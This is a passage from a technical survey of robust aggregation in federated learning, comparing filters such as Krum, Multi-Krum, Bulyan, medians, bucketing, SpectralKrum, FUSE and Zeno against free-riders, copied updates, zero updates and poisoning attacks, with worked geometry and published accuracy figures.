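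A specialist client with one rare class, by contrast, gets too little weight. If its entropy is 0.1 and four other clients score 2, SpectralFed gives it 1.2% of the weight, even though it is the only client that can teach the model that class. Ukaye and colleagues argue that entropy can value clients with minority labels, but this holds only if those clients have other classes too. Alignment gives the specialist credit for its own class, but averaging over all the classes dilutes that credit.

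Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026) tested such clients in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, but did not test spectral entropy. On CIFAR-10, the shared model recognised 40.0% of rare-class images with equal weights, 38.2% with ShapFed's alignment weights, and 61.2% with their new method, CELM.

For each client's model, CELM searches for an artificial image that produces the highest possible output for a given class. A high output suggests that the client trained on that class. The server divides the credit for each class among the clients, then averages each client's shares across classes. If there are ten classes and only one client holds a particular class, that client can therefore get about a tenth of the total weight from that class alone. The server computes these weights during the first 5% of rounds and then freezes them, so a client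 that trained honestly at first would keep its weight even if it later stopped training honestly.

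## Distance-based outlier filters

A distance-based filter evaluates an update by how close it is to the others. Researchers designed these filters to tolerate Byzantine clients, which may send anything. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) covers clients ranging from stalled machines to colluding attackers who know every honest update. Because the filters screen for updates that are too far from the others, they tend to favour low-information updates, which are often unusually close.

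### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues first showed that averaging can't withstand even one attacker. If nine honest updates add up to H, a tenth client can make the average of all ten equal any vector U by sending 10U − H.

The server could apply the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule withstands one attacker but not two working together. The first sends a vector far from the honest updates, which pulls the average of all the updates away from them. The second sends that average, which has the smallest possible total squared distance, so the server applies it.

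Krum, the filter that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, avoids the trap by ignoring distant updates. With n clients, of which the server assumes f are attackers, it works as follows:

1. The server computes the squared Euclidean distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each client i, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, N(i): s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², where j runs over N(i).
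3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so with 20 clients it can allow for up to eight attackers. Its guarantee also needs honest updates to be independent draws around the true gradient g, with a typical distance from g of less than ‖g‖/η, where

η² = 2 [ n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

Krum's output then points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from g, so training still makes progress. The condition is strict. For ten clients and two attackers, η is 6, so the noise in an honest update must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. For 100 clients and 20 attackers, it must be less than about a thirty-sixth. Quadrupling the batch size only halves the noise.

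The server also has to choose f, but the number of attackers is rarely known. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (Yang and Imam, 2025) estimates f from the data by looking for a jump in each client's sorted distances. In tests with 100 clients, 48 of them malicious, this version was about as accurate as Krum in most cases. But the tests covered only attacks that send large random vectors, add noise or flip labels. Copies and zero updates may produce no such jump, because they lie close to other updates.

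### Rules that use more than one update

Krum keeps only one client's update, while Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, usually with m = n − f. Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum, but *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust. The paper measures a rule's robustness by the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average to the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average.

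For 20 clients and two attackers, their bounds put this ratio between 1 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case. But Krum's ratio stays near or above 1 even with a single attacker, while Multi-Krum's lower bound approaches zero as the share of attackers falls.

Bulyan addresses a weakness that *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar et al., 2019) describes. An attacker sends the average of the honest updates with a large change to one parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the noise in each honest update has length 2, or only about 0.002 per parameter. The honest average is 2 away from each honest update, while honest updates are about 2.8 apart. The attacker can therefore shift one parameter by almost 2, a thousand times the usual noise, and the malicious update will still be closer to the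 honest updates than they are to each other.

Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to collect n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages only the values closest to the median. This adds protection, but Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers than Krum because it needs at least 4f + 3 clients to withstand f attackers. With 20 clients, it tolerates up to four attackers, compared with eight for Krum.

Two simpler rules combine all the updates instead of selecting clients. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all the updates. The server approximates it by repeatedly averaging the updates, weighting each one by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate.

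### Why a zero update looks typical

Suppose every honest update is m plus noise of length s, where m is the update every client would send without noise. In a model with many parameters, independent noise vectors are almost at right angles to each other and to m. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the squared distances between updates.

| Pair of updates | Squared distance | With ‖m‖ = 1 and s = 2 |
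|---|---|---|
| Two honest updates | 2s² | 8 |
| Honest update and zero update | ‖m‖² + s² | 5 |
| Honest update and m itself | s² | 4 |

The zero update is closer to each honest update (squared distance 5) than the honest updates are to each other (squared distance 8). With nine honest clients, one zero update and f = 2, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. The zero update scores 6 × 5 = 30, and each honest update scores 5 + 5 × 8 = 45. Krum therefore selects the zero update, and the model doesn't change. The same thing is likely to happen in the next round, so one free-rider could stop training altogether.

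In Blanchard and colleagues' system, the server treats a missing update as a zero vector, so Krum could select the zero vector of a client that dropped out.

An update equal to m would score even better, at 24, if it replaced the zero update. Selecting m would be ideal for the model, but a free-rider can get close to m with a delta-weight update.

The zero update looks more typical than an honest update when ‖m‖ < s, or equivalently when honest updates have a cosine similarity below 0.5. This can't happen under the conditions of Krum's guarantee, which for ten clients and two attackers requires s to be less than ‖m‖/6. But as training converges, m shrinks while the noise from random batches usually remains, so many training runs will eventually reach ‖m‖ < s.

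The calculation depends on the noise being independent. If some honest clients have similar data, their updates lie closer together than 8, and Krum may select one of them instead of the zero update. When honest clients send very similar updates, the zero update is the outlier and Krum rejects it.

Attackers can exploit the same geometry. *Fall of Empires* (2019) describes an attack in which every attacker sends the honest average, reversed and scaled down. In the example above, they would send −0.1m, whose squared distance to each honest update is 1.21 + 4 = 5.21. Krum would select this vector, and the model would move slightly backwards.

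Bareilles and colleagues' worst case for Krum also involves zero updates. In a 20-client version, nine honest clients send the same vector e, while the other nine honest clients and two dishonest clients send zeros. The honest average is half of e, but Krum selects zero because the two dishonest clients' zeros break the tie.

The other rules are less vulnerable to a single free-rider, though not immune:

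- Multi-Krum with m = 8 would include the zero update and seven of the nine honest ones, which shortens the aggregate by about an eighth.
- The geometric median would give the zero update about twice the weight of an honest one, because the zero update is at distance 1 from m and the honest updates are at distance 2.
- The coordinate-wise median can copy the free-rider's zeros into the aggregate. Suppose there are eight honest clients and one free-rider, and near convergence honest values are equally likely to be positive or negative. Zero is the middle value whenever exactly four of the eight are positive, which happens for 27% of parameters.

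### How copies attract the filter

Copying exploits Krum more directly, because the distance between identical updates is zero. For example, seven clients might send the one-parameter updates 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, where two of the 4s are copies of an honest one. With f = 2, Krum scores each update using its three nearest neighbours. Each 4 has two neighbours at distance 0 and one at distance 1, so it scores 1. The update 3 scores 3, the updates 1 and 2 score 6, and 0 scores 14. Krum selects 4 because it has the lowest score, although the five honest updates average 2.

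| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Average without the copies | 2 |
| Average of all seven | 2.57 |
| Median (coordinate-wise or geometric) | 3 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging five updates | 3.2 or 3.4, depending on how it breaks a tie |
| Krum | 4 |

Every robust rule in the table gives a result further from 2 than the plain average does. Bulyan would need 11 clients to allow for two attackers. Krum's selection also depends on how many neighbours it counts. A version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) discards the f farthest updates instead of f + 1, so it counts four neighbours here. The update with value 3 then scores 4 and each update with value 4 scores 5, so the rule selects 3.

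With many parameters, the copies get the best (lowest) scores by a wide margin. If the updates from eight honest clients are each 8 apart in squared distance and two copiers repeat one of them, each of the three identical updates scores 0 + 0 + 4 × 8 = 32, while every other honest update scores 6 × 8 = 48.

Krum still selects a real update here, so training continues. If the data are IID, this does little harm because one client's update is about as good as another's. With non-IID data, the model learns mostly from the client whose update the others copied.

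### The mimic attack

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this into an attack called mimic. All the attackers copy the same honest client's update in every round. The server can't tell these exact copies from the original.

To choose the victim, the attackers watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data and compute their first principal component. They then copy a client whose updates lie far out along it. The attackers need to see other clients' updates to do this, and an ordinary server doesn't reveal them. But a client with Sybils can get a similar effect by submitting its own update several times.

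Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them attackers. In the non-IID case, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the honest clients. The last column shows the effect of bucketing, a defence that averages updates in random pairs before applying the rule.

| Rule | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID | Accuracy, non-IID with bucketing |
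|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Plain averaging held up best because the only damage is a change in weights. The victim's update counts six times out of 25, and every other honest client keeps a weight of 4%. Centred clipping, which did nearly as well, also averages the updates, but first limits each one's distance from a reference point to a fixed maximum, so it never discards a client completely.

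The filters can fail even when nobody attacks, because honest clients with common data can crowd out rare data just as copies do. Suppose an odd number of clients each hold either +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. The true average is close to 0, but Krum and both medians output whichever value is more common. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same problem on a version of the digit data in which each class was about half as large as the one before. With no attackers and non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.8%, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The two largest classes make up about 75% of such a dataset and the three largest about 88%, so the models trained with these filters had learned little beyond those classes.

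### Averaging in random buckets first

Bucketing works in three steps:

1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them at random into buckets of b updates each.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies Krum, a median or another rule to these averages.

Each average mixes several clients' data, so the averages resemble each other more than the original updates do. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance between two honest averages is b times smaller. However, one attacker contaminates a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can be up to b times higher. In their mimic test, 20% of clients were attackers and b was 2, which can contaminate about 40% of the buckets. Their proof for Krum holds only when less than 25% of inputs are bad, while the proofs for the medians hold for up to 50%. This may partly explain why Krum recovered least.

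Bucketing also reduces the harm from a zero update, but it doesn't expose the update. With b = 2 and the earlier values of ‖m‖ = 1 and s = 2, two honest averages have a squared distance of 4. An average of one honest update and one zero update has a squared distance of only 3.25 from an honest average, so Krum still selects it. For any bucket size, the free-rider's average is closer to the honest averages than they are to each other whenever ‖m‖ < s. But the selected average now contains half of an honest update, so training slows down instead of stopping.

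Non-IID data limits any such rule, because the server can't always tell an attacker from an honest client with rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every training method leaves an error at least proportional to the attackers' share times the gradient dissimilarity between honest clients. The error can vanish if the model is large enough to fit every client's data at once, because the honest gradients then shrink to zero together.

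### Mimicry in newer tests

Mimicry was still hard to stop in 2025. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* reports tests of five attacks on four datasets with 17 clients. The mimic attackers copied an honest outlier that had many other honest updates around it, which makes the copies harder to notice. This attack was often the most damaging of the five, whether the server used a robust rule alone, bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which comes from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself.

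The next table shows accuracy under whichever attack reduced it most, with four attackers and strongly non-IID data. The figures are averages over all of training and four rules: Multi-Krum, the two medians and a trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter.

| Defence | Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust rule alone | 70.7% | 45.2% | 17.7% |
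| With bucketing | 84.6% | 59.2% | 18.0% |
| With nearest-neighbour mixing | 85.6% | 69.2% | 17.9% |
| With weighted loss | 92.1% | 73.4% | 46.9% |
| With weighted loss and mixing | 92.6% | 74.9% | 49.7% |

On CIFAR-10, neither bucketing nor mixing made any real difference. Bucketing also stops working when more than a quarter of the clients are attackers, because the recommended bucket size, n/(2f) rounded down for n clients and f attackers, is then one. This happens, for example, with 17 clients and six attackers.

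The weighted loss makes honest clients' updates more similar, which means a smaller s in the earlier notation. Each client gives more weight to examples whose labels are rarer in its own data than in an agreed target mix, and less to examples whose labels are more common. If half of a client's photos show dogs and the target is a third, each dog photo counts two thirds as much as usual. The smaller s should also make zero updates easier to detect, but none of the five attacks used them.

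In FoundationFL, one defence in the comparison, the server finds the update farthest from the extreme values and adds eight copies of it before applying a robust rule. Accuracy with this defence was only 20.5% under the most damaging attack on handwritten digits. A zero update often lies near the middle of the range, so the server might well choose to copy it.

### Making the distances cheaper to compute

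Krum compares every pair of updates across all parameters, which is slow for large models. But it uses only the distances, and a random projection can preserve these in far fewer dimensions. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, use one as follows:

1. The server draws a random matrix with k rows and one column per parameter. It can draw a new one each round so that attackers can't prepare for it.
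2. It multiplies every update by the matrix, which gives a short vector of k numbers.
3. It runs the filter on the short vectors to get a weight for each client. Krum gives one client a weight of 1 and the others 0.
4. It applies these weights to the original, full-length updates.

Each row of the matrix measures the difference between two updates along one random direction. A single measurement is unreliable, but the errors largely cancel over many rows. Zuo and colleagues used k = 4,096, which gives a typical error of about 2% in a squared distance. The distances of 8, 5 and 4 in the earlier example would change by less than 0.2, so Krum would still select the zero update. Random projection therefore preserves the filter's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Projection onto principal components, as in SpectralKrum, can change the distances much more, because it drops everything outside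 those components.

For M clients and p parameters, the number of operations falls from roughly M²p to Mp + M²k. With 50 clients and 11.2 million parameters, it falls from 28 billion to about 0.6 billion. In tests with 50 clients on CIFAR-10, Krum's running time fell from about 8 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

Zuo and colleagues proved that if the projection keeps all squared lengths within a factor of 1 ± ε, the bound on the error caused by attackers grows by a factor of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). The ε they can guarantee is much larger than the typical error of 2%, because the proof covers every combination of the updates, not just the differences between pairs. For 50 clients and a 1% chance of failure per round, 4,096 rows guarantee only ε = 0.52, which roughly triples the bound. An ε of 0.1 would require about 109,000 rows.

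In practice, projection usually changed accuracy by a few percentage points, in either direction. Under the attack from *Fall of Empires* on CIFAR-10, Krum's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8% with 10% attackers and rose from 64.4% to 74.6% with 30%. Krum applies only one update per round, so when two clients have nearly equal scores, a small error in the distances can change which one it chooses and alter the rest of training.

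Bulyan sometimes lost accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 46.0% when 30% of clients sent random noise. This may be because Bulyan's second step examines each parameter separately, while a random projection mixes all the parameters together. For the same reason, the method doesn't work with the coordinate-wise median.

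## Projection and distance filters compared

A distance-based filter such as Krum measures how near an update lies to other updates, while a projection filter measures how much of an update lies along a few chosen directions and how much lies outside them (the residual). Suppose three honest clients send (4, 0), (5, 0) and (6, 0), so the first axis is their only principal component (without subtracting the mean). The update (15, 0) then has a residual of 0 even though it is far from all three, while (5, 1) has a residual of 1 even though it is close to them.

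Either filter can accept an update that adds no new information. The vector (5, 0) passes both tests whether the client produced it by training, copied it from the second client or resubmitted the last aggregate.

### SpectralKrum

Tripathi and colleagues designed SpectralKrum to combine the two measurements. They expected honest updates to lie closer together after projection, because much of what is peculiar to one client should fall outside the main components. After three warm-up rounds that use a median, each round works as follows:

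1. The server takes the last 50 aggregates, subtracts their mean and drops the longest and shortest 10%.
2. It computes the principal components of the rest and sets a residual limit at the 98th percentile of the aggregates' own residuals.
3. It projects each client's update onto the components, which gives a short vector.
4. It computes Krum scores from the short vectors and keeps the n − f − 2 clients with the lowest scores, where n is the number of clients and f the assumed number of attackers.
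5. It removes any of these clients whose full update has a residual above the limit. If nobody is left, it keeps the one with the smallest residual.
6. It averages the remaining full-length updates and stores the result as the newest aggregate.

Because step 4 keeps several clients, the method resembles Multi-Krum more than Krum.

Tripathi and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients so unevenly that some had only a few classes. In each round, ten clients trained a small network with about 10,000 parameters. The experiments covered nine rules and seven scenarios, one without an attack, over more than 56,000 rounds. The table shows accuracy averaged over all rounds for two attackers and five of the nine rules. The DnC column is for a version that filters updates by the size of their projection.

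| Scenario | Krum | Multi-Krum | DnC | SpectralKrum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26.8% | 51.7% | 51.6% | 44.5% | 57.8% |
| Reversed updates | 26.4% | 50.9% | 50.9% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Flipped labels | 27.3% | 50.4% | 50.5% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Min-max perturbation | 26.4% | 50.8% | 50.9% | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| Gradual drift of the components | 27.4% | 47.5% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 54.7% |
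| Steering within the components | 26.4% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Backdoor | 27.8% | 50.7% | 51.2% | 47.2% | 57.5% |

Krum's accuracy was 26% to 28% under attack and just as low without one, so the attacks had little effect on it. Krum applies a single client's update per round, and here that client may have data from only a few classes. Multi-Krum uses the same distances but averages several clients' updates, and its accuracy was almost twice as high.

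Multi-Krum uses only distances and DnC only projections, yet their results differed by at most 0.5 percentage points in six of the seven scenarios. SpectralKrum, which combines the two approaches, was behind Multi-Krum in six scenarios and level with it in the seventh. Tripathi and colleagues write that SpectralKrum matched or exceeded both DnC and Multi-Krum under the drift and steering attacks, but their figures support only the tie with Multi-Krum under drift. SpectralKrum's overall average ranked fifth among the nine rules.

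SpectralKrum beat the geometric median by ten points under the steering attack, but so did Multi-Krum and DnC. In this attack, attackers estimate the server's components and adapt their updates to them.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. SpectralKrum was more accurate under five of the six attacks than without any attack, which suggests that results varied considerably between runs. The comparison also omits plain averaging, so it does not show how much the filters reduce accuracy when every client is honest.

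According to the paper's text, the default settings would replace the projection with the coordinate-wise median. The code evidently did not do this, since that median reached only 35.7% under the steering attack, 14 points below SpectralKrum.

### Why some poisoned updates escape

A client that trains on flipped labels still uses ordinary images and the ordinary training procedure, so its update can be a new combination of directions that honest clients also use. The residual does not measure how an update combines those directions.

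Suppose the components cover the first two of three axes. Two honest clients with different data send (2, 1, 0.1) and (−1, 2, 0.1), and a client with flipped labels sends (1, −2, 0.1). All three updates have a residual of 0.1, so the residual does not distinguish the flipped update from the honest ones. Distance does not help either, because the flipped update and the second honest update are equally far from the first honest update.

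An update and its exact reverse also have equal residuals, so if SpectralKrum stops a reversed update that the attacker has not scaled up, the Krum step is responsible.

A min-max perturbation stays within the normal variation among honest updates, so it need not produce an unusual distance or residual. SpectralKrum's accuracy did not fall under this attack, but the geometric median's accuracy was almost eight points higher. With flipped labels, the gap was 18 points. Tripathi and colleagues suggest combining the projection with a median but did not test the combination.

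A different experiment shows more clearly that the two families can fail on different attacks. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Krum with BOBA, which checks whether each update fits a mixture of one direction per class. On CIFAR-10, when attackers sent a reversed version of the honest average, accuracy was 62.8% with Krum and 10.9% with BOBA. When they shifted the honest average by an amount within the honest clients' spread, accuracy was 22.2% with Krum and 72.0% with BOBA. The test put BOBA at a disadvantage, because clients multiplied their updates by their loss, and BOBA assumes that the shares in a mixture add up to 1. But Yue and colleagues also concluded that every defence they studied had a weakness of its own.

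### Free-riders and copies

No published study appears to have run both projection and distance filters on free-riders or copied updates. Nakamura compares the properties of seven free-rider detectors, none of which is Krum or a filter that uses principal components. Recasens and colleagues test FRIDA against STD-DAGMM and simple statistics such as the norm.

The closest test covers distance and similarity filters but not projection filters. Xu and Lyu (2020), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, added two free-riders to ten honest clients that trained on handwritten digits. The free-riders drew every entry of their updates at random between −1 and 1. Multi-Krum resisted them to some degree but lost accuracy, and FoolsGold failed because honest updates resembled each other more than the random ones did. Plain averaging still worked because random entries average out to zero.

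Xu and Lyu's own method also worked, removing the free-riders within five rounds. It gives each client a reputation based on the cosine similarity between its update and the aggregate. However, Nakamura cites a report that the method does not work against delta-weight updates, which point in roughly the same direction as the aggregate.

For other combinations of update and filter, the result has to be worked out geometrically. In the earlier example, honest updates share a part of length 1 and each adds independent noise of length 2, so any two of them have a squared distance of 8. A random vector as long as an honest update has a squared distance of 10 from each of them, so Krum tends to reject it. If the free-rider makes its vector less than about three quarters as long, the squared distance drops below 8 and Krum ranks it above honest updates.

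Noisy copies have a less obvious effect. Suppose one copier joins nine such honest clients, f is 2, and the added noise is r times as long as the copied update. Krum then scores the updates as follows, and the lowest score wins:

| Noise (r) | Copy | Original | Other honest updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 42.7 | 40.5 | 48 |
| 1 | 70 | 45 | 48 |

With r = 1, Krum ranks the copy last but still selects the original, because the copy is closer to the original than any honest update is. A copier can therefore give its victim too much influence even when the filter rejects the copy.

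The next table gives a verdict for each type of update under four tests. The projection test flags low scores and the residual test flags high residuals. Both use components from the current round and do not subtract the mean. The similarity test flags a client whose update has unusually high cosine similarity to another client's. "Measured" means an experiment tested this case or a close equivalent, and "derived" means the verdict follows from the geometry.

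| Update | Krum | Low projection score | High residual | High pairwise similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero update | Misses it if honest cosines are below 0.5 (derived) | Catches it (derived) | Misses it (derived) | Undefined (derived) |
| Random noise | Catches it in part (measured) | Catches it unless it is long (derived) | Catches it unless it is long (derived) | Misses it (measured) |
| Single delta-weight update | Usually misses it (derived) | Usually misses it (derived) | Usually misses it (derived) | Misses it (derived) |
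| Exact copy | Misses it and favours it (measured) | Misses it (derived) | Misses it (derived) | Catches it, but also the original (measured) |
| Noisy copy | Misses it if the noise is small (derived) | Usually misses it (derived) | Catches it if the noise is large (derived) | Catches it if the noise is small (measured) |
| Honest update from rare data | Often rejects it (measured) | Rejects it if there are too few components (derived) | Rejects it if there are too few components (derived) | Keeps it if no other client has such data (derived) |
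| Poisoned update inside the honest subspace | Unknown | Usually misses it (derived) | Misses it (derived) | Catches groups but not lone attackers (measured) |
| Poisoned update partly outside it | Misses small changes (derived) | Misses it if it also has an honest part (derived) | Catches it (measured) | Catches groups but not lone attackers (measured) |

The Krum verdicts on exact copies and rare data come from Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments. *LEGATO* (2021) reports a similar result for poisoned updates, where identical ones form a large cluster that Krum rates as more trustworthy. The similarity verdicts on copies and poisoned updates come from tests of FoolsGold against Sybils, and the measured residual verdict comes from Xie and colleagues' monitor. Krum's accuracy with flipped labels in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment is too low to support a verdict on poisoned updates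 inside the honest subspace.

None of the four tests reliably detects a single delta-weight update, so combining them would not help much. If ten honest updates of equal length have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.2, the last aggregate has a cosine similarity of about 0.38 with each honest update in the next round. Every honest client's highest similarity also rises to 0.38, so a rule that compares highest similarities cannot distinguish the free-rider. A rule that compares average similarities could, but it might also flag an honest client with very typical data.

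### Honest clients wrongly excluded

Krum discards all clients but one in every round. With ten clients and f = 2, SpectralKrum discards at least four, even if all ten are honest. The effect on rare data depends on whether a filter keeps discarding the same clients. These counts don't measure that, and Tripathi and colleagues report only accuracy.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, try to keep honest outliers. Their server already knows that a few clients are honest and uses them as a reference:

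1. It projects all updates onto two principal components.
2. It sets a radius equal to the distance between two of the known honest clients on this map.
3. It forms clusters of clients that lie within this radius of each other, and finds the cluster that contains the known honest clients or lies closest to them.
4. It drops the other clusters but keeps isolated points for a second look.
5. A small neural network places artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. The server then clusters again, and an isolated client joins the honest cluster if the artificial points bridge the gap.
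6. It averages the full-length updates of the real clients in that cluster.

Without any attack, EnCAgg reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging and 73.5% for Krum, so it lost far less of what honest clients contributed than Krum did. The projection helped modestly. In a news-recommendation test with 10% attackers, removing it lowered the scores by about 0.7 points, while removing the artificial points lowered them by only about 0.1.

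EnCAgg accepts updates that lie close enough to honest ones, so a delta-weight update would probably pass. A zero update might pass too if honest updates are widely scattered.

Sun and colleagues directly measured the wrongful exclusion of honest clients. They studied a form of federated learning in which each client multiplies its update by its loss, which gives more influence to clients on which the model performs poorly. These clients legitimately send long updates, so a filter that rejects long updates wrongly rejects these clients. Their method, FUSE, uses 20 labelled examples per class to compute the direction in which each class would push the model. It then fits each update as a weighted sum of these directions, with no negative weights. The server rejects updates whose weights add up to far more than is typical, then rejects those with the largest residuals until the number of clients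 removed reaches the expected number of attackers.

FUSE excluded between 0% and 9.7% of the honest updates from high-loss clients. On CIFAR-10, under the most damaging of seven attacks, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients was 63.6% with FUSE and 9.8% with Krum.

Because FUSE allows no negative amounts, reversing an honest update usually changes its residual, unlike with principal components. A zero update would still pass, since its amounts and residual are all 0, but the server could catch it by also setting a minimum total amount. FUSE may also protect rare data better than principal components, because a class gets its own direction even if only one client holds it. However, the server needs labelled examples of that class, and Sun and colleagues' guarantees assume that images of a class look alike across clients.

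### Computing cost, memory and settings

In Tripathi and colleagues' tests, Krum took 7 milliseconds per round, Multi-Krum 8, DnC 167 and SpectralKrum 1,312. These times probably depend more on the code than on the methods. Trimmed mean took 406 milliseconds and the coordinate-wise median 29, although both mainly sort the values of each parameter. Comparing 50 stored aggregates of 10,000 parameters takes about 25 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in milliseconds.

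The method of calculation matters more for larger models. Krum's computation grows only linearly with the number of parameters (*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, 2020). Karimireddy and colleagues object that some spectral methods need a number of operations that grows quadratically, which would be about 125 trillion for ResNet18.

A server can avoid this by using the small matrix G, which holds the dot product of every pair of updates. G also contains everything Krum needs, because the squared distance between updates i and j is

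‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ

The server can also compute cosine similarities, projection scores and residuals from G. Once it has G, running all four tests in the table of verdicts takes little more computation than running one.

This shortcut needs only the current round's updates. SpectralKrum also has to store old aggregates. For ResNet18, 50 of them take up about 2.2 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and the components take up about another 2.2 gigabytes if the server stores them in full.

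Krum has one main setting, the assumed number of attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows what caution costs. For n clients, f actual attackers and f̂ assumed ones, it bounds the squared error of a close variant of Krum, relative to the honest updates' spread, by

6(n − f) / (n − f − f̂)

With 20 clients and two attackers, the bound is 6.75 if the server assumes two and 10.8 if it assumes eight.

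SpectralKrum needs the same number and at least six more settings: how many components to use, how many aggregates to store, how many of them to trim, the percentile for the residual limit, the length of the warm-up and the minimum number of clients to keep. In the formula Tripathi and colleagues give, a higher percentile raises the residual limit and lets more updates through, although they write that it makes the test stricter.

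## Measuring an update by its effect on the loss

Projection and distance give only indirect evidence of an update's value. A server with suitable test data can measure the value directly by applying the update to a copy of the shared model and checking whether the loss falls. If L(w) is the loss of model w on the test data, the score of an update Δ is

score(Δ) = L(w) − L(w + Δ)

A positive score means that the update improves the model on that data. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule called Zeno that filters updates with this test. Zeno subtracts a penalty for the update's size from each score, then averages the updates with the highest results.

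For example, suppose a model has parameters x and y and its loss is ½(x² + y²). The model is currently at (2, 2), where the loss is 4.

| Update | Loss afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest update (−1, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Exact copy of it | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The same update, four times as long | 4 | 0 |
| The same update, reversed | 6.5 | −2.5 |
| Zero update | 4 | 0 |
| Noise (0.7, −0.7) | 4.49 | −0.49 |
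| Last aggregate (−0.5, −0.5), resubmitted | 2.25 | 1.75 |

Unlike a residual, the score distinguishes an update from its reverse. But a copy of an update scores as well as the original, and the delta-weight update scores higher than both because it combines the work of several clients.

An update's leave-one-out value, the change in loss when that update is left out of the average, does not identify the copier either. Suppose client A sends (−1, 0), client B sends (0, −1), and a third client copies A. The average of all three gives a loss of 2.278, and leaving out either A or the copy lowers it to 2.25. Both therefore get a value of −0.028, while B gets 0.222. These values show that one of the two matching updates is redundant, but not which client did the training.

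### Choosing clients by their effect on accuracy

An early method used this kind of test to find clients whose data did not suit the task. Nagalapatti and Narayanam (2021), in *Game of Gradients*, let the server choose clients as follows:

1. The server gives every client the same relevance score and picks five clients for the round.
2. It averages the updates of different groups of these clients, and measures each resulting model's accuracy on its own validation data.
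3. It estimates each client's Shapley value from these accuracies, using ten random joining orders out of the 120 possible ones.
4. It replaces each selected client's relevance score with 75% of the old score plus 25% of the new Shapley value.
5. It picks the next five clients at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of their relevance scores.

The method was tested on a model that had to recognise handwritten even digits. Six of the ten clients held even digits, and the other four held odd digits with even labels, such as 1s labelled as 0s. The server had 1,000 validation images. Accuracy fluctuated throughout the 100 rounds under plain averaging but rose smoothly under the new method. The six clients with even digits had consistently higher relevance scores than the other four.

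How strictly step 5 excludes clients depends on the units of accuracy. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, a client with a lead of 0.1 over another client is only 11% more likely to be picked. In percentage points, the same lead is 10, and the client is about 22,000 times more likely to be picked. A server that used percentages could easily stop selecting an honest client after a few poor rounds.

Nagalapatti and Narayanam also scored clients using only the validation images of a single digit. Clients that held 2s scored higher than the others on images of 2s, so the server can identify a specialist this way if it has examples of the specialist's class. They did not test copied updates, which would receive the same Shapley value as their originals.

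### Gauntlet: giving each participant its own data

Copying is a practical problem in open training projects, where strangers contribute computing power and can see each other's updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) introduces Gauntlet, a scoring system for one such project, which anyone can join without approval. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in cryptocurrency.

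Each participant uploads its update to its own cloud storage and publishes the key for reading it, so another participant can download the update and submit it as its own. A participant can also register several times and submit the same update under each identity. Participants must upload during a short window at the end of each round, which leaves little time for copying but does not prevent it.

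Gauntlet assigns every participant different training text in each round. A validator, which plays the server's role in judging updates, then checks whether the update helps more on that text than on other text:

1. The validator picks a few participants at random.
2. For each one, it measures how much the update lowers the loss on the participant's assigned text and on random text:

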